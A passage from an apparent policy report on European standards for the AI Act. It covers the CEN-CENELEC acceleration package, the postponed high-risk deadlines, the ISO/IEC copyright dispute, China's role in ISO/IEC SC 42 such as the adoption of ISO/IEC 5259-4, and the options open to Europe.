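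In slides to the Council of the EU, JTC 21's secretariat gave three reasons for the delay: the standards were complex and the first of their kind, consensus among so many interests took time, and many of the experts who joined had never drafted a standard. The Commission's timing probably contributed too, since JTC 21 began work on M/593 while the legislators were still changing the Act.

In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted what they called an exceptional package to make the standards available by the last quarter of 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes the two main measures. The first was to have a small group of experts already active in JTC 21 finish six of the most delayed drafts, which would then go to the working groups for information and final comments. The second allowed CEN and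 CENELEC to publish a draft without a formal vote if it passed the public enquiry.

The measures raise concerns about fairness and quality. A small group has more control over the wording than a full working group, and the public cannot see who employs its members. Skipping the vote could do more harm, because JTC 21 will deal with comments from the enquiry only in the next version of the standard. A flaw already pointed out could therefore remain in the version companies first use. If the Commission has listed that version, following the flawed clause may count as evidence of compliance.

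CEN-CENELEC reply that the enquiry is still open to everyone, that they consulted the EU-funded organisations for consumers, workers and small firms, and that the measures are temporary. This is a fair answer to the charge of secrecy, but it does not help people whose comments have to wait for the next version. For them, the main safeguard is the Commission's assessment, because the Commission can refuse to list a defective text.

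The package has not yet solved the problem. When European Parliament Research updated its briefing on 21 October 2026, EN 18286 was the only harmonised standard available for the Act, and the others were still in development.

### The new dates for high-risk systems

The missing standards helped to persuade the legislators to postpone the rules for high-risk AI. In *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which they signed on 8 July 2026, they also blamed delays in setting up national authorities and a shortage of alternative guidance. The new dates are:

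- 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, instead of 2 August 2026
- 2 August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products, instead of 2 August 2027

If a provider lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before the relevant date, it can generally keep selling identical units without meeting the new requirements, until it significantly changes the design. This gives companies some reason to launch a product early and then avoid significant design changes, which is not what a safety law is meant to encourage.

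In December 2025, when the postponement was still a proposal, ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) predicted that it would not significantly affect JTC 21's work. The postponement does give the committee more time to finish and the Commission more time to assess the results. But the dates are fixed, so the rules will apply even if some standards are still missing.

The regulation also requires the Commission to request documents that help companies comply with the AI Act and other product laws together. These documents are to build on harmonised standards already listed in the Official Journal, so further delay in JTC 21 would delay them too. Machinery will instead have AI requirements in its own law. Until standards for those requirements exist, machine makers may use the AI Act's standards.

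### Who owns the text

Sales of standards help fund the work of ISO, IEC and the national bodies that belong to CEN and CENELEC. Experts who contribute to a European standard assign the exploitation rights to CEN and CENELEC for the benefit of those national bodies. When a European standard reproduces an international one, ISO and IEC also have a copyright interest in it.

The Court of Justice's 2024 judgment on access to harmonised standards, *Public.Resource.Org*, disturbed this arrangement. A person who can get the European version of an ISO standard free has little reason to buy the original. In December 2024, ISO and IEC sued the Commission in the EU's General Court over access to harmonised standards that contain their texts.

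The dispute gives ISO and IEC a reason to be careful about what they let CEN and CENELEC copy. If they withheld permission for texts likely to become harmonised standards, JTC 21 would have to write more of its own text. It could also cite the international document without reproducing it, but a small company might then get the European standard for free and still have to buy the ISO standard to understand it.

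EN 18286 is less exposed because it is a European text. An adopted standard on terminology would not cause the same conflict either, if it stayed outside the Official Journal. The difficulty arises when an ISO or IEC standard is good enough for the Commission to list as it stands, which is also when the "international first" policy would save the most work.

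## How much can China shape the AI standards Europe uses, and what should the EU do?

China can propose, draft and vote on international AI standards, and in May 2025 Europe adopted, without changes, a standard whose drafting China had led. But China has no vote on whether Europe adopts such a standard, or on whether following it counts as evidence of compliance with the AI Act. Its influence on the Act's own standards therefore seems small so far, although a European standard could still incorporate a Chinese-led test method by citing it.

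### Posts and projects in SC 42

China hosted SC 42's first meeting, in Beijing in April 2018. New America's *Chinese Interests Take a Big Seat at the AI Governance Table* says that the Chinese government wanted to advance global standards on the ethical and social effects of algorithms.

Much of the recent information about China's role comes from SESEC, a European standards expert's office in China co-financed by the European Commission, CEN, CENELEC and ETSI. SESEC observes meetings of China's national AI committee, which supplies the country's experts to SC 42. SESEC's *Report on SAC/SC42 Plenary Meeting 2025* (2025) puts the number of registered Chinese experts at 106 in July 2025, after the committee had recruited 23 in the previous year. By December these experts had led six published SC 42 documents and were leading five more, according to SESEC's *Report on the Second Standards Week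 of SAC/TC28/SC42* (2025). Those figures equal roughly one in seven of SC 42's published texts and one in ten of its current projects, based on Portail Qualité's totals for July 2026.

The table compares countries in SC 42 using the list of officers from its parent committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024), information from SESEC, and SC 42's own *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, 2024).

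| Posts in SC 42 | China | United States | EU countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chair and committee manager, November 2024 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Heads of the five working groups, November 2024 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Heads of the five working groups, December 2025 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Project editors reappointed in October 2024 (27 posts) | 2 | 2 | 7 |

In 2025 China took over the working group on data, which an American had led. It already headed the group on computational methods. Irish experts head the groups on foundational standards and trustworthiness, and the trustworthiness group's work is closer to what the AI Act requires of high-risk systems.

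These figures do not show that China changed any text. The head of a group can influence its agenda, and an editor prepares the draft that everyone else comments on, but both need experts from other countries to agree. A researcher would have to compare successive drafts and the comments on them to find out whose wording survived, but ISO keeps SC 42's working documents behind a login.

The October 2024 resolutions do record some disagreement. SC 42 agreed to ballot its members on a Chinese-edited project, a framework for describing machine learning models. The United Kingdom and the United States objected. Austria, France, Luxembourg and Sweden abstained, and no EU country voted against. The project went ahead and is now among the five that China leads.

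Members seem to object to many new projects, whoever proposes them. At the same meeting, four countries, including Germany, objected to an Indian-edited project on the quality of generative AI output, and two objected to a Korean-edited one on documenting ethical implications. This suggests that the objections to Chinese projects were not Western resistance to China with Europe on the sidelines.

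### Secretariats and national plans

China has also taken on more committee secretariats across ISO as a whole, and a country that holds a secretariat organises the committee's work and can help set its agenda. China held 71 in early 2022, according to Austrian Standards, and 90 in March 2025, according to Clingendael's *China's rise as a standards power*. Clingendael calls this the second-highest number after Germany's 134, but its own table lists 92 for the United States. France has 82, so Germany and France together hold more than twice as many as China. Clingendael acknowledges that the total does not show how strategically important China's committees are, and the United States holds the secretariat of SC 42.

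The growth is a result of government policy. In October 2021 the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a National Standardisation Development Outline. Clingendael describes a policy of developing national and international standards together to make the Chinese system internationally compatible by 2035. Central and regional governments reportedly pay companies that lead the development of standards. Practitioners said that, as a side effect, many contributions are of doubtful technical quality and their volume can slow committees down. If companies are paid to lead projects, the number of projects they lead partly reflects the subsidy.

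China's main document on AI standards is a set of guidelines that its industry ministry issued in 2024. The ministry set targets for 2026 of at least 50 new national and sector standards and participation in at least 20 international ones. The second target is modest, because participating can mean much less than leading. In July 2025 the national AI committee's working group for international standards made more ambitious plans to turn Chinese standards into international ones and to take leadership roles in AI governance, trustworthiness and data. It also planned to monitor CEN and CENELEC.

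But most of China's work on AI standards is domestic. By December 2025 its programme had grown to 344 planned national and sector standards, while Chinese experts had led or were leading 11 international documents. The domestic priorities included protocols for AI agents and a scale for grading how "intelligent" phones, televisions and earphones are. At the December meeting Yang Lei, of the institute that runs the committee's secretariat, described a move to a "closed-loop" system in which China supplies its own chips, models and tests. SESEC concludes that China aims to build a sovereign system at home and to influence technical norms abroad.

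### The International Telecommunication Union

Chinese companies' proposals for facial-recognition standards at the ITU often come up in arguments about China and AI. They are a reasonable concern for countries that buy surveillance equipment and look to the ITU for guidance, but they have little relevance to the AI Act, whose standards draw on the work of SC 42.

China is also stronger at the ITU than in SC 42. China's industry ministry represents it at the ITU, and a Chinese official, Houlin Zhao, was ITU secretary-general from 2015 to 2022. Clingendael reports that in 2019 Chinese companies submitted 830 technical specifications on wired communications, more than Japan, the United States and South Korea combined. This is also a count of proposals, and wired communications has little to do with high-risk AI.

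### Where Europe can stop a clause

Suppose Chinese experts wanted an international standard to include a clause on a particular way of testing AI systems, and hoped the clause would end up in EU law. It would have to pass through five steps.

| Step | China's part | Who can stop or change the clause |
|---|---|---|
| SC 42 accepts the project | Can propose it and nominate an editor; has one vote | Other national bodies |
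| Working group drafts the text | Experts, and sometimes the editor or head of the group | Experts from other countries |
| National bodies vote on the draft | One vote | Other national bodies |
| JTC 21 adopts the text, cites it or writes its own | No vote | European national bodies |
| Commission decides whether to list the standard | No vote | The Commission, then Parliament or a member state by objecting |

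China has the most influence in the first three steps, but European countries also take part in those, and each has a vote. At the fourth step, a Chinese company's European subsidiary may supply an expert, but that expert has no vote.

A clause could most easily pass unnoticed at the fourth step. ETUC reported in June 2025 that JTC 21 had taken most of its 11 published documents from ISO and IEC. If a text is only background, European bodies have little reason to check it line by line. The European Commission's review is stricter, but it covers only standards intended for the Official Journal.

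### A Chinese-led standard that Europe adopted

ISO/IEC 5259-4 went through the first four steps. It describes how an organisation can ensure the quality of the data it uses to train and evaluate AI, from planning and collection to labelling and disposal. SC 42 approved the project in October 2020 and published the standard in July 2024. SESEC lists it among the six documents whose publication Chinese experts led.

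By September 2024 JTC 21 had voted on a proposal to adopt the whole 5259 series directly, according to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024). CEN approved the fourth part on 18 May 2025 "without any modification" (notice reproduced by iTeh Standards). National bodies had until November to make it a national standard and withdraw any conflicting standards. A text developed under Chinese leadership is therefore now a standard in every EU country.

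The legal effect is much smaller. The Estonian standards body, EVS (2025), lists no EU directive or regulation for the document, so a company that follows it gains no presumption of conformity. For the AI Act's rules on datasets, JTC 21 is writing its own standard, prEN 18284, which was still a draft in July 2026. The adopted text also offers only general guidance for organisations of any kind and prescribes no particular services, platforms or tools, so it is hard to see what commercial or political advantage China could get from it.

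A second document, ISO/IEC TS 4213, may matter more. Chinese experts also led this one, which covers how to measure the performance of AI that sorts things into classes. JTC 21's work plan of August 2024, which ETUC published, says that Europe probably did not need to adopt it, because the planned standard on trustworthiness could refer to it. Such a reference can have legal effect, because if a listed European standard specified the method in ISO/IEC 4213 for measuring accuracy, companies would need to use that method to benefit from the presumption.

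The choice of method can be important. A program that screens job applicants might be right 95 per cent of the time overall but far less often for a small minority. A standard that required only the overall figure, and not results by group, would hide the problem.

The reference may not appear, because JTC 21 has since divided its trustworthiness standard into parts on logging, transparency and human oversight, none of which is mainly about accuracy. China is leading a revision that will turn the 2022 specification into a full international standard. ISO lists the new text as a draft that its members can comment on, so European bodies can still influence it.

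There is no sign that Europe has rejected a text because China led the work on it. JTC 21 decided to write its own risk management standard even though a German, Peter Deussen, edited SC 42's guidance on the subject. JTC 21 cited the "specificities of the European context", a reason that would apply equally to an American or German text.

### American companies

Some critics of the AI Act's standards worry more about American companies than about China. Corporate Europe Observatory criticized Big Tech in its complaint about JTC 21, and Thierry Breton objected to the votes of non-European companies in general.

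The record of SC 42 gives them some support. JTC 21's work plan names the editors of the first two international AI standards that Europe adopted. An IBM employee put forward by Germany edited the one on terminology, and a Microsoft employee from the British delegation edited the one on machine learning systems. The table above counts the IBM employee among the seven editors from EU countries, so it understates the part played by American companies. Chinese companies could also gain influence through employees who represent European countries.

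Terminology also matters more than it sounds, because later standards build on its definitions. Judging by posts held, American firms and officials have had a larger part than China in the international texts Europe uses. But the same caution applies to them, because an editor's employer does not show who won the argument over a definition.

### Contesting China's role

One answer is for Europeans to compete harder in ISO and IEC, in alliance with like-minded countries. Clingendael argues that Europe still gives standards too little priority and risks falling behind in the next wave of technology. China prepares its positions through about 870 national committees that mirror those of ISO and IEC. It can sometimes persuade other countries to vote with it, and by September 2019 it had signed 90 agreements on standards with 52 countries and regions. European countries each consult their own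 industries and often vote differently. Each country has one vote, so they could easily outvote China if they agreed. The Commission's plans for better coordination, in the 2022 strategy and again in October 2026, rest on similar reasoning.

The four EU abstentions in October 2024 fit this diagnosis, but they don't show that Europe lost anything. A framework for describing machine learning models may be useful whoever edits it. Bloc voting also has drawbacks. Clingendael notes that the rules officially forbid countries to align their votes, although practitioners say it happens. If Europeans voted against proposals because they were Chinese, they would weaken the principle that proposals are judged on technical merit and find it harder to object when others did the same.

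A narrower version seems more promising, in which European bodies could agree early on which projects are likely to feed into the AI Act's standards, share their technical objections and send experts to those groups. The revision of ISO/IEC 4213 would be an obvious candidate. This requires people and money more than diplomacy, and there were already complaints in 2022 that both were in short supply.

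### Cooperating with China

Those who favour cooperation argue that common standards let companies sell in both markets with fewer changes, because Chinese and European engineers use the same terms and tests. The EU's 2022 strategy offered China continued dialogue, and China's 2024 AI guidelines include openness and collaboration among their four principles. China's AI committee planned closer ties with CEN, CENELEC and ETSI for 2026. SESEC says the aim is "more global exposure and opportunities for Chinese products".

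Europe and China already cooperate to some extent. Europe has financed successive SESEC projects since 2006 to promote European and international standards in China and to gather information. SESEC also contributed to the World Internet Conference's *全球人工智能标准发展报告* (2025), a report on the development of AI standards worldwide. An expert from a Chinese research academy and John Higgins of the International AI Governance Association led the work. Most contributors were Chinese companies, including Huawei and Alibaba, but Nokia's Shanghai joint venture also took part.

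Sceptics can point to the limits of China's openness. In December 2025 China published three national standards on large language models, and Siemens was the only foreign company that helped develop the first two. China also does not always use the international standards it leads. Its experts lead work on ISO/IEC TS 25568, on the risks of generative AI, but Alibaba Cloud staff who contribute to it are also drafting a Chinese standard on the same subject. They borrowed the international framework but expected to change the technical content too much for the result to count as an adoption of the international standard. Many Chinese experts wanted to publish the national version first, to gain a first-mover advantage.

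Cooperation can still be useful. China has adopted SC 42's standards on AI terminology and management systems, and Europe has adopted the terminology standard. Agreeing on vocabulary requires little political compromise from either side. Cooperation also keeps Europeans informed, since they know about the Alibaba Cloud draft only because SESEC attended the meeting. It is less likely to produce a common standard on acceptable risk, because each side has its own law to implement.

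### Leaving standards to the market

*In Support of Market-Driven Standards*, by Bauer, Erixon and colleagues at the Brussels institute ECIPE, argues that Europe's system works because companies from anywhere can bring their expertise and settle on the best solution by consensus. They acknowledge that China's attempts to bring standards under political control are a problem, but think more European control is the wrong response, because companies that the EU shuts out may write their own standards or adopt someone else's. Giving the decisions to national bodies also turns one European debate into 30 national ones, which large multinationals can afford to attend but small firms cannot.

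They also think the fear of China is exaggerated. In 3GPP, the organisation that writes mobile network standards, Chinese companies made up 15 per cent of the members in 2022, compared with 28 per cent from the EU and 21 per cent from the United States. They propose helping more European companies take part.

The argument is strong for mobile networks, where phone makers and network operators have good reason to agree because they all lose if their equipment cannot connect. The AI Act's standards have a different purpose. A standard on bias in recruitment software, for example, protects job applicants, who neither buy nor sell the software and take no part in negotiations between companies. A solution that suits every company may still protect applicants badly. The warning about 30 debates also applies less to AI, because JTC 21 has always worked through national bodies. ECIPE's remedy, more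 European participation, is easier to accept than its diagnosis because it would help under any of these approaches.

### Writing separate European standards

JTC 21 has mostly chosen to write separate texts for the Act's core requirements. Such texts are the most effective protection against unwanted foreign influence, Chinese or American, because Europeans control the wording from the first draft. But they are slow to write, as the missed deadlines show.

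The main objection to separate standards is that they divide the market. A company that sells recruitment software in Europe and Asia may need one set of procedures for EN 18286 and another for customers who ask for an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Large companies can absorb the cost more easily than small ones. Other countries may also use the international text as their model instead of the European one, which would reduce Europe's influence abroad.

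The objection assumes that everyone else would use the international standard, but China's practice casts doubt on this. In October 2025 China published a national standard on AI risk management that takes its description of the process from SC 42's guidance, ISO/IEC 23894, but adds its own risk levels and a method for calculating them. Europe is basing its own standard on the AI Act's definition of risk. A company that followed only the international guidance would therefore still have work to do in both markets.

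Europe can reduce the burden of divergence by departing from international standards only where the law requires it. JTC 21 already does this to some extent, but it could go further by listing each clause where a European standard departs from the ISO or IEC text and explaining why. Companies would then know what they had to change, and European experts could take the same list to SC 42 when the international standard next came up for revision.
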